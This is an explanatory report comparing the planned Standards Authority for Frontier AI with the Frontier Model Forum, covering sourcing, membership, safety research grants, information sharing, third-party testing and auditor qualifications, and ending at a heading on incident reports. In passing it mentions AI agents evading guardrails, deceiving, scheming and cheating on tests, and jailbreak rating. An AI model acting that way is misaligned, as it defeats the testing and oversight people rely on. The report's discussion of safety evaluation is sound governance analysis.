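# How the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI differs from the Frontier Model Forum

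## What SAFA is and how much is known about it

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is the tentative name of a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to set up to write safety and security standards for the most advanced AI models. The plan became public on 24 September 2026, when the technology news site The Information published *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed sources. The three companies already belong to a similar-sounding body, the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), an industry non-profit that they founded with Microsoft in 2023.

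The Forum is an existing association whose members share safety knowledge and publish advice, while SAFA is a planned body that would set requirements an outsider could check. The Forum has published its rules and its work, but SAFA has no known public charter, and nearly all the detail about it traces back to one article. So it matters whether each claim about SAFA was confirmed by a company, told to a reporter by unnamed people, or inferred.

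### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability. The exact test differs from body to body.

A best practice is a recommended way of working that nobody has to follow. A standard is a written requirement precise enough for someone to check whether a company has met it. "Keep your internal cybersecurity strong" is a best practice, while "Give an outside tester the model at least 14 days before release" (an invented example) would be a standard, because the tester can compare the date it received the model with the release date. A standard can still be voluntary, but if a company claims to follow one, others may check whether it does.

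Standards usually come from formal committees, and one such effort on frontier AI is already under way. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to help write a risk-management framework for the most advanced general-purpose systems by consensus. SAFA would therefore not be the only body working on frontier AI standards. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) points to significant ambiguity over what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it, and who should do it.

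A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs or pays for, and that sets rules for its members and checks that they follow them. The usual example in discussions of SAFA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit that is funded by its members' fees, writes and enforces rules, and is overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

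The US government also has a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It tests frontier models by agreement with developers. *Frontier Models*, on the unsigned reference site AI Governance Handbook, lists agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and says CAISI has no legal power to make anyone submit a model. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving it without a permanent head.

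### Hassabis's design of July 2026

The idea for SAFA comes from Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google's AI lab, DeepMind. His paper *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, made public on 14 July 2026, suggested that the United States create a "Standards Body". He argued that AI companies are in a commercial and geopolitical race, that the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and that the field is not giving itself time to deal with the technical risks. The paper describes the proposed body in enough detail to compare it with what came later.

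The model was a federally overseen public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation, much like FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, developers who publish their models for others to run and change. Industry would probably provide most of the money, and the body would need a lot of it to hire world-class technical staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale testing.

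Under Hassabis's proposal, the body would choose benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and keep them up to date. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Hassabis expected the title to carry prestige. Frontier Labs would be encouraged to adopt best practices such as vetting key staff and publishing model cards (documents that describe a model's technical details).

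At first the labs would share their models voluntarily, for review up to 30 days before release. Read literally, 30 days is the maximum, so a lab that shared its model two days before launch would still fit the description. The review would cover dangerous capabilities, with cybersecurity and biological threats named first, and could include tests of whether an AI agent tries to get around its safety guardrails or shows signs of deception. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs in areas that touch national security. After release, labs would work with the body on any critical vulnerabilities found.

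The second stage is much tougher, because a frontier model would have to pass the assessment before anyone could deploy it in the US market. This formalisation "could quickly follow" once the assessment had proved effective and robust. The rule could apply to open and closed models from any country, with an exemption for those below the frontier. Hassabis did not say who would decide whether the assessment had proved itself, or what legal instrument would make a voluntary review mandatory. These are large gaps, because the move to a mandatory review depends on both.

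The essay covers the tests more carefully than the law. Labs would have a say in designing the first evaluations, which is a fairly obvious weakness because a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them. To address this, Hassabis proposed that the body eventually build its own held-out tests, which the labs would never have seen. The evaluations would change often, perhaps every quarter at first, so that the body could retire tests that had become too easy. Third-party auditors, outside organisations that check a model or a lab against stated requirements, would help with the work.

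If the situation became serious enough, the body could tighten the system, up to coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. This is the most drastic power in the design, but Hassabis's essay covers it in part of one sentence and gives no trigger or procedure. He presents the whole scheme as a first American step towards shared international standards.

### The plan reported in September

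Ten weeks later, according to The Information, the three companies were going ahead on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. An earlier plan for a body with federal involvement had stalled.

The details come mostly from outlets that relay the article. The fullest account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Stan (2026) covers the plan in English in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, on the technology site The Next Web. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) ran a short notice, *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*. All three describe a body that would write standards for testing before release, for reporting safety incidents and for the qualifications of outside auditors.

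A working group was also discussing who might serve as chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. The possible candidates reported include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to President Trump; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that does AI research. Some of the people on the list had not been formally approached, and the sources could not confirm that all of them were still under consideration.

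Set against the July essay, the reported plan looks like this:

| Hassabis's design, July 2026 | SAFA in the September reports | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA as the template | The same template, per Stan | Survives |
| The body decides which models count as frontier models | The same, per 李 and 信報 | Survives |
| Third-party auditors help with assessments | SAFA would set the auditors' qualifications | Survives, with more detail |
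| Voluntary review up to 30 days before release | Voluntary standards and support for third-party testing before deployment; no number of days | Survives in part |
| Federal oversight | None, per The Information | Dropped |
| The body tests models, with federal agencies in some areas | The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test | Unknown |
| Passing becomes a condition of US deployment | No detail | Unknown |
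| Money mostly from industry | No detail | Unknown |
| Board with independent experts and open-source representatives | Names for a few top posts; no detail on the board | Unknown |
| Possible coordinated slowdown | No detail | Unknown |

Only one row is marked "dropped", but that change probably affects several of the others. A private body can ask a lab to submit a model, but it probably could not keep a model off the US market without government backing. The SAFA plan therefore has no visible way to carry out the second stage of Hassabis's design. This is an inference, and the companies may have a solution they have not made public.

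Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. But he concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are legally difficult and will need government support. If he is right, a SAFA without government involvement could take on safety standards much more easily than limits on the rate of progress.

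The companies would presumably fund SAFA, as Hassabis wanted, since the plan doesn't involve government. Nobody has reported a budget or how the companies would divide the cost.

### How good the evidence is

The firmest evidence for the joint effort is OpenAI's statement on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that grew out of Hassabis's proposal for a self-regulatory body similar to FINRA. The news agency AFP reported the statement in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), published in The Straits Times. The story has no matching confirmation from Google or Anthropic, although Hassabis and Amodei had both argued publicly for common standards.

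OpenAI's confirmation came nine days before the name SAFA appeared in the press, and it referred to a proposal that includes federal oversight. It therefore cannot confirm the absence of government oversight, the launch date or the list of tasks. Editors also differed over how far along the project was. The AFP headline described the companies as "working to create" a body, while the summary line of CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) described them as "considering" one.

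Everything specific to SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Earlier in September, the outlet's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in talks before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September. That report also relied on unnamed people, and OpenAI's statement confirmed its central claim within days, so the outlet may well be right about the plan too. But people inside a working group tend to know what the group is discussing, which may differ from what their companies will sign.

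Later reports add detail but don't independently confirm the story. Several outlets give the same list of tasks because they are all repeating one article or each other. Stan acknowledges this, attributing the tasks to reports that followed The Information's story and noting that The Next Web had not verified the plan independently.

Some details also shift as they travel:

- **Oversight.** The Information wrote that the body would have no government oversight. In 信報 it would have no *direct* government oversight. The extra word leaves room for some indirect government role, and there is no telling whether it reflects something the sources said or just a translator's caution.
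- **The chief executive.** Stan wrote that members of the working group had considered several well-known figures. In 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), an item on a Chinese finance portal, the companies had already approached Krishnan. The portal labels the item as AI-generated from third-party data, so the approach to Krishnan needs a better source before anyone relies on it.
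- **Enforcement.** 李 described SAFA as a mechanism with more power to enforce than the Forum, and able to take part directly in testing. 信報 called the standards voluntary, and Stan noted that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

The enforcement claim deserves the most suspicion because it alone bears directly on how SAFA differs from the Forum. 李 attributed many other points to people familiar with the matter, but not this one, so it reads as the reporter's own conclusion. It may prove correct, since a body that certifies auditors would have something to enforce. As for the testing half of the claim, however, the same article says the working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models at all.

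The one useful lead in the machine-written item is 金融界's report that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had confirmed several weeks of contact with Anthropic and Google DeepMind over safety coordination, including talks about a shared standards body. This is consistent with AFP's report and adds a named source. However, it is second-hand and concerns the talks, not the design that leaked later.

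### The position in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, there are no known reports of a launch, a charter, an appointment or a decision to abandon the plan. The latest coverage of SAFA found dates from late September. The companies' reported target runs into early 2027, so they have not missed it. Ten weeks without news is weak evidence of whether the plan is going ahead, because its backers had been discussing it in private from the start.

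On 29 September, five days after The Information's article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact in which they promise to police themselves. Its four layers of checks include independent oversight at board level and evaluators from outside the company, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. President Trump called it "morally binding". The signing was not SAFA's launch. The accord is a set of promises with a longer list of signatories, and nothing in Basu's account connects it to SAFA. However, three of the signatories are the companies behind SAFA, and a standards body could make promises about outside evaluators precise enough to check. It is unknown whether the companies mean to use SAFA for that.

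Two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It opens with an outline for legislation and a list of steps that Anthropic has taken by itself. In that opening, Amodei credits the White House accord with advocating evaluators inside the labs and does not mention a joint standards body.

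## What the Frontier Model Forum does and what its members owe it

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. In their launch plan, they promised to write a charter, set up an executive board and consult governments and civil society. They also promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, which the Forum's current description of itself does not mention. That October they appointed the first executive director, Chris Meserole, who had run an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*.

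Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The dated announcements in the Forum's *Publications* list include no later arrivals or departures. On 4 June 2026 Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, named six members to a US House subcommittee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When the Forum released a new rating scale in November, executives from all of them except Meta supplied statements. This is weak evidence that Meta has left, because the Forum's home page named only the four founders long after Amazon and Meta joined. Six is therefore the best count for December 2026. xAI and Nvidia, which both signed the White House accord in September, are not on the list.

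The Frontier Model Forum is legally a non-profit business association. Member fees fund it, a board of member representatives oversees it, and it does not lobby. Its three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards development, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information.

### Conditions of membership

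To join, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The other conditions in the Forum's *Membership* page concern safety and commitment. A member must:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks;
- give evidence that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review may lead it to delay or suspend a deployment;
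- give evidence that it supports outside research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of how frontier AI affects society;
- take part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

The condition on safety reviews is the most substantive. A company has to show that its process could stop a release, but it doesn't have to show that the process ever has, or name the test result that would cause a delay. Two companies with very different levels of caution could therefore both qualify. The financial condition is the only one that includes a number, but it specifies a length of time and the page doesn't give an amount of money.

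These are also conditions for joining. The page lists no schedule for checking whether members still meet them, and no duty to send the Forum a model or follow its advice.

These rules don't let the Forum inspect, penalise or expel a member. Its charter or bylaws may allow it to remove one, as those of many associations do, but the Forum doesn't advertise such a power and there is no known case of its use.

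### Best practices and the technical reports

Most of the Forum's visible output is writing. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports, and had sent comments to US agencies. The briefs are short papers on subjects from red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) to the security of AI agents.

The technical reports cover frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which labs set out how they will handle severe risks from their most capable models. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) breaks such a framework into steps. A lab first identifies the most important risks, then sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. It assesses whether a model has reached a threshold. If the model has, and could enable serious harm, the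 lab adds safeguards. The framework also covers how the lab governs these decisions.

In a hypothetical case, a lab might set its threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. If tests showed that a new model could do this, the lab might offer the model only to customers it had vetted.

Four reports from 2025 each cover one part of this process: capability assessments, risk taxonomy and thresholds, mitigations, and third-party assessments. The fifth, from February 2026, applies the whole process to cyberattacks.

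The Forum's publications are closer to surveys than to rulebooks. The Forum calls its overview of capability assessments a snapshot of current practices. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) leaves the choice of baseline as an open question that common industry practice might help to settle. The baseline is what a lab compares a model with when it judges how much risk the model adds. Almost any capable model adds risk compared with a world without AI, but the same model may add very little compared with models already on sale. Two labs with different baselines could therefore adopt the same threshold and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

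The Forum says its members have moved closer together on some subjects. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) says a May 2025 brief on biosafety highlighted an emerging industry consensus on one core threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities may require further assessment or stronger safeguards. An earlier brief sorted the results of biological safety tests into those labs should make public, share only with trusted experts, or keep private.

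The Forum's most concrete product is a scale for comparing jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack abilities, presented in November 2026 in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Assessors score each one on how much capability it gives an attacker, how broad that capability is, and how easy the technique is to use and to discover. The headline of Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) likened the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

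The jailbreak rating scale is at version 1.0, and the Forum is taking public comments on it until 21 December 2026. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. The scale would be of little use if they didn't. A lab can use the ratings to decide what to fix first, but the announcement doesn't require anyone to fix anything.

### The AI Safety Fund

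The Forum has pursued its second mandate, advancing the science, mostly by paying other people to do research. Its four founders set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors: Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. The fund's size is more than $10 million according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, and $12 million according to the annual report. Either figure is more than three times the Forum's own operating revenue for fiscal 2025.

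The AI Safety Fund's first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety evaluations, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. The second gave a little over $5.2 million to 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Apollo Research received money to build monitors for scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues aims its users don't share. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

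The Forum said in the annual report that it had allocated more than $10 million in total. The two rounds come to about $9.2 million, and the report does not account for the rest.

The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the research group SecureBio developed. It has 322 questions, with photographs and micrographs, on how to fix practical problems in virus research. An AI model that does well on it could help a vaccine researcher, or someone trying to make a weapon, get past the kind of obstacle that stops laboratory work. Safety teams, regulators and academics can get the test. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but when the annual report came out, it was still waiting for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

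The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, originally ran the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* stressed in 2024 that Meridian did so independently. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began managing the fund directly.

This arrangement is awkward because one purpose of the fund is independent evaluation of frontier models, and an association of AI developers now manages grants to researchers who may test those developers' products. The second round of grants doesn't look timid, since it paid for work on scheming and on weaknesses in language models. However, the fund had called for those proposals in late 2024, while Meridian was still in charge. Grants that the Forum plans from start to finish will be a better test of whether it will fund such work. The Forum intends to spend the remaining money on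 narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research.

### The information-sharing agreement

The third mandate led to the Forum's most unusual achievement, a legal agreement under which direct competitors tell each other about dangers in their products. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* appeared on 28 March 2025, after about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers. All the members signed. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

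- **Vulnerabilities.** These are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from).
- **Threats.** These are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share details of possible attackers and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern.** These are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in developing biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

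At first, only member firms could receive the information. Sharing is voluntary, so a company can sign the agreement and still withhold a particular discovery. Meserole called the arrangement a "side agreement" in the June testimony, and the published conditions of membership do not include signing it.

Before the signing, the Forum had tried sharing information on a small scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum made sure researchers at the other firms heard about them. The formal agreement added legal protection. Competition law limits what rival companies can discuss, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on which security information they may exchange.

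Eleven months after the signing, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. It also planned a trial of sharing with companies outside the Forum. The update is good evidence that the channel works but much weaker evidence of how well, because the Forum did not say how many reports there were or which companies had contributed, and gave no example of an attack prevented.

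The most specific account of the agreement in use dates from April 2026. *Frontier Model Forum*, a business-advice article that cites Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share methods of detecting Chinese attempts at adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's model against the rival's terms of service. The article is a weak source for the details, but its account fits the Forum's public work. The Forum had published a brief on adversarial distillation in February, and Meserole spent part of the June testimony on the subject, arguing that the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. The three companies also had a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying their models cheaply, so this episode is little evidence of whether they would share something embarrassing.

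The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also describes sharing information with governments as voluntary. For example, a developer might brief an agency on early findings from its own red teaming.

### How much the Forum has changed

In its annual report, the Forum claimed a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks. By February 2026, every member had published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

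It is hard to establish the Forum's part in this from the dates. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, about a year before the Forum's first brief on what such a document should contain. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, three months after the brief. But all six companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which required them to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. That deadline explains the timing at least as well as the brief does, and it also explains why xAI, which was not a member, published a draft in the same month.

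The Forum didn't invent the frameworks and probably wasn't the main reason its members adopted them. It may well have made them more alike by giving the labs common terms and a place to compare methods. The Forum has not offered the evidence needed to show this, which is a comparison of members' frameworks before and after the technical reports, alongside those of companies outside the Forum.

The jailbreak scale has a similar history. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale, developed with its own partners, whose four measures were nearly identical to the Forum's. The Forum apparently turned that draft into a scale that executives at five members would endorse. That is useful work for an industry association, because companies can't use a scale to compare their findings if only one lab backs it.

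The Forum wrote an agreement that six competitors' lawyers would accept, and the AI Safety Fund paid for specific research that others can now use. Both would have been harder without the Forum, though part of the credit for the Fund's work belongs to the philanthropic donors and to Meridian.

None of this has made members equally safe. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI, itself a grantee of the fund, found that safeguards on models from Anthropic and OpenAI held, while those on one of Google's models could be broken for under $300. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* reported that leading companies' safety practices were uneven in depth and quality and fell short of emerging global standards. It reviewed companies rather than the Forum, but its findings suggest that shared advice hasn't been enough to bring practice up to a common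 level.

### Complaints and the Forum's answers

The most direct complaint, from a participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, is that the full sharing agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how, or whether, the Forum enforces it. The same participant was glad that the Forum exists, arguing that companies might agree to share sensitive safety research privately with other labs when they would never publish it.

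The Forum argues for confidentiality on the grounds that some of the material is dangerous. A collection of working jailbreaks, for example, would help attackers as much as defenders. It has also said that its arrangements protect the companies' intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law. These are decent reasons to keep the shared material secret, but weaker reasons to keep the terms of sharing secret, since the Forum could presumably publish the agreement's rules without revealing any jailbreaks.

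The Forum's record on its promise of public tools is mixed. According to a summary by the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the launch post listed plans for technical evaluations, benchmarks and a public library of solutions. The Forum's briefs and reports are free to read, and the fund has produced tests that outsiders can obtain. But the Forum said in the February 2026 update that some of the resources it hopes to develop will be too sensitive for public release, and that it would look for ways to share them more selectively.

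The Forum has given no comparable answer on enforcement. In the June testimony, Meserole defended voluntary channels for exchanging information between companies and the government, arguing that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. Meserole did not claim that the same approach would produce binding standards.

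## What each body does about standards, testing and incidents

According to the September reports, SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the labs' existing promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for outside auditors. 李 lists all four tasks, while 信報 and Stan leave out the one about promises. No company has confirmed any of these tasks on the record.

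The Forum already does something close to three of these tasks. Setting auditor qualifications would be new.

### Third-party testing before release

SAFA would "support" testing, which could mean paying outside testers, giving them a secure place to work, or requiring labs to give them access. Nobody has reported which of these the working group intends.

The nearest thing at the Forum is written advice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is a 17-page report on how member firms use outside testers, and it divides their work by purpose:

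- **Confirmation.** The outsider checks the lab's own work, for example by rerunning its tests, or by asking whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology.
- **Robustness.** The outsider tests the model with different methods, which can include attacking its safeguards.
- **Supplementation.** The outsider lends the lab expertise that it lacks. A biosecurity specialist might design a test for the lab's own staff to run.

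A specialist who only supplements the lab's work is more like a contractor than an independent checker. A lab could pay a specialist to design a test, then run the test itself and truthfully announce that a third party had taken part. If SAFA wants third-party testing to mean independent testing, its rules will have to exclude such arrangements.

The Forum wrote that few organisations can do this testing rigorously and securely, that its members want different things from it, and that results are hard to compare because technical standards are lacking. SAFA would offer a firmer version of the Forum's work on testing if it set requirements, but would be more like the AI Safety Fund if it only paid for tests.

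### The same advice as guidance and as a standard

The Forum's guidance on when to bring in outside assessors falls far short of a standard. According to the summary of the Frontier Model Forum report, developers "may" engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", taking into account the model, its intended use, the assessor's qualifications and the risk. The main text repeats the sentence without "may", but neither version requires developers to do this.

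This advice is sensible, but nobody could show that a lab had broken it. One lab might give a tester access to the model for two days and another for six weeks, and both could say they had followed the guidance.

A checkable version has to settle at least five things. The right-hand column is invented:

| What the standard must fix | The Forum's guidance | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|---|
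| Who tests | An assessor with independent judgement and expertise in the risk | An organisation on a published list, with no financial stake in the lab |
| With what access | Whatever suits the task, with no more information than necessary | The release version and a version without safeguards |
| For how long | No minimum | At least 14 days, all of them before release |
| Against which threshold | Thresholds in the lab's own framework | Taking over a set practice network without human help in at least 2 of 10 attempts |
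| Who sees the result | The developer; ways of sharing findings more widely need more work | SAFA sees the full report and the public sees a summary |

Written out as a rule, it might look like this:

> *This example is not a real or proposed rule.* The developer must give a listed assessor the release version of the model and a version without safeguards for at least 14 days before release. If the version without safeguards takes over the practice network in two or more of ten attempts, the developer may not release the model until the assessor has confirmed that its safeguards prevent this. The assessor must send SAFA the full report, and the developer must publish a summary on the day of release.

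An auditor could check most of this from a calendar, a list of names and a test log, without judging whether the lab took testing seriously.

The precision also has drawbacks. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten may still be dangerous, and an unskilled tester may fail to bring out what a model can do. Fourteen days may be too long for a small update and too short for a model with new abilities. The Forum's looser wording is reasonable because a model far from any dangerous threshold needs less checking than one close to it. A standard could set lighter rules for weaker models, but it would have to define which models count as weaker.

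The threshold would probably be the hardest of the five to agree on. Labs now choose their own thresholds and their own baselines for measuring added risk, so a common standard would require at least some of them to change how they make release decisions.

### Making old promises specific

SAFA's task of putting labs' voluntary safety commitments into practice comes closest to repeating the Forum's work. 李 writes that SAFA would clarify how labs should carry out these commitments. 金融界 says SAFA would turn them into specific standards of practice, which is a stronger claim because a body could clarify a commitment just by publishing another explanatory report. But the 金融界 item is machine-written, so its wording deserves less weight.

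The labs make many of these promises in their frontier AI frameworks, and the Forum's technical reports already explain how to carry out those frameworks. The first report, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), describes developers using different methods, partly because their resources, expected model capabilities and deployment plans differ. The Forum can record such differences without deciding which are acceptable, as SAFA would have to do.

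A lab that promises to test every model "before deployment" could mean before the first customer gets the model, or weeks earlier, before the lab's own engineers start using it to write code. Testing by either date would keep the promise. A standard would have to specify one date, and if it specified the earlier one, some labs might have to change their schedules.

SAFA's standards would be firmer than the Forum's, but not necessarily stricter. If the three founding companies simply write down what they already do, all three will meet the standard on the first day. That standard would still have some value, because outsiders could see if a founder later fell below it and other companies would have a definite level to reach, but it would do little to make the founders safer.

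### Deciding who counts as an auditor

Setting qualifications for auditors is the one clearly new function. 李 describes a certification system for both audit organisations and individual auditors. 金融界 mentions auditors of models and auditors of labs. A model auditor has to find out what the model can do, while a lab auditor has to read internal documents to check whether the company follows its own rules, for example whether it really held back a launch after a bad test result.

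The Frontier Model Forum expressly excluded broader auditing and regulatory compliance from its 2025 guidance, and described standards for qualifying and accrediting assessors as still at an early stage. It listed the qualities of a good assessor, including clear methods, knowledge of the risk in question and the ability to keep sensitive material secure. It also planned a follow-up publication to relate its terms to the testing and accreditation standards of other industries. But there is no sign that the Forum itself approves or rejects assessors.

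Auditing frontier AI developers could be very demanding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper proposes four assurance levels, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even against deception. According to the paper, even the best third-party AI assessments today lack features that are normal in more established industries.

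If SAFA adopted anything like these levels, it would probably need several auditor qualifications, because someone fit to review one system for two weeks may not be able to detect that a company is hiding evidence. The definition also implies that SAFA would have to write some requirements before it could get far with certifying auditors, since auditors need a standard to audit against.

Auditors are also in short supply. Very strict qualifications might leave so few approved that labs had to wait for one before every launch, while very loose qualifications would let a lab pick an auditor who was unlikely to find anything. SAFA could start with provisional approvals and tighten them later, but the early audits would then be less trustworthy.

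### Whether SAFA should test models itself

李 and 信報 report that the working group has not decided whether SAFA should run its own safety and capability tests. The US government already does some of this testing through CAISI.

CAISI's agreements with the labs came in two rounds. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described both as ongoing, under updated memoranda of understanding. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. So all three companies behind SAFA already have an arrangement for government testing.

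According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward and carry out other research. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings.

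Some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up as frontier models need more complex testing, according to 李. Some want to add tests to those CAISI already runs.

The worry is plausible. More than 40 evaluations is about two a month if the count starts with the August 2024 agreements. CAISI now has agreements with five developers, and its director resigned in July. But the press heard the worry from unnamed people, and it comes from a group with a stake in the matter. A second reporter named 李, of the news agency Cailian Press, describes the working group as representatives of the three companies. CAISI tests these companies, and they have published no figures on its staff or budget to support the point.

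SAFA would have some advantages as a tester. It could probably draw on its founders' money, and it could cover risks outside CAISI's main focus. NIST's announcement is about capabilities that bear on national security. An AI agent that cheats on its tests might not count as a national security matter, but Hassabis wanted a standards body to look for that sort of behaviour.

The drawback is duplicated work. If both bodies tested the same model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, the lab would have to prepare access twice and answer two sets of questions. Two organisations would handle a version of the model without safeguards, so thieves would have two places to steal it from. The two bodies would also hire from the same small pool of experts. Some duplication is useful. The Frontier Model Forum pointed out that confidence grows when several independent parties reach similar conclusions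 by different methods. A second test that just repeats the first adds much less confidence.

A more serious risk is that labs would choose the easier tester. CAISI tests by agreement, so a lab that expected a bad result there could take its model to SAFA alone and advertise the pass, or use both and publicise only the better result. Both bodies might then feel pressure to soften their tests so that labs kept coming. There is no evidence that this has happened with frontier models, but the incentive is easy to foresee. SAFA could reduce the risk by requiring a lab to disclose every outside test of a model before release, including the ones that went badly. Or the two bodies could agree on who tests for which risk, with CAISI keeping any tests that need classified information.

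SAFA would also have its own conflict of interest if it both tested models and certified auditors, because it would be competing with organisations whose approval it controlled. It would be simpler for SAFA to write the requirements and leave the testing to CAISI and qualified outsiders. That would fit the four reported tasks, none of which requires SAFA to run tests. The companies have not said whether they favour this arrangement. Analysts cited by 李 at Cailian Press think SAFA's success will depend partly on avoiding overlap with government bodies.

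### Incident reports and the wiki case

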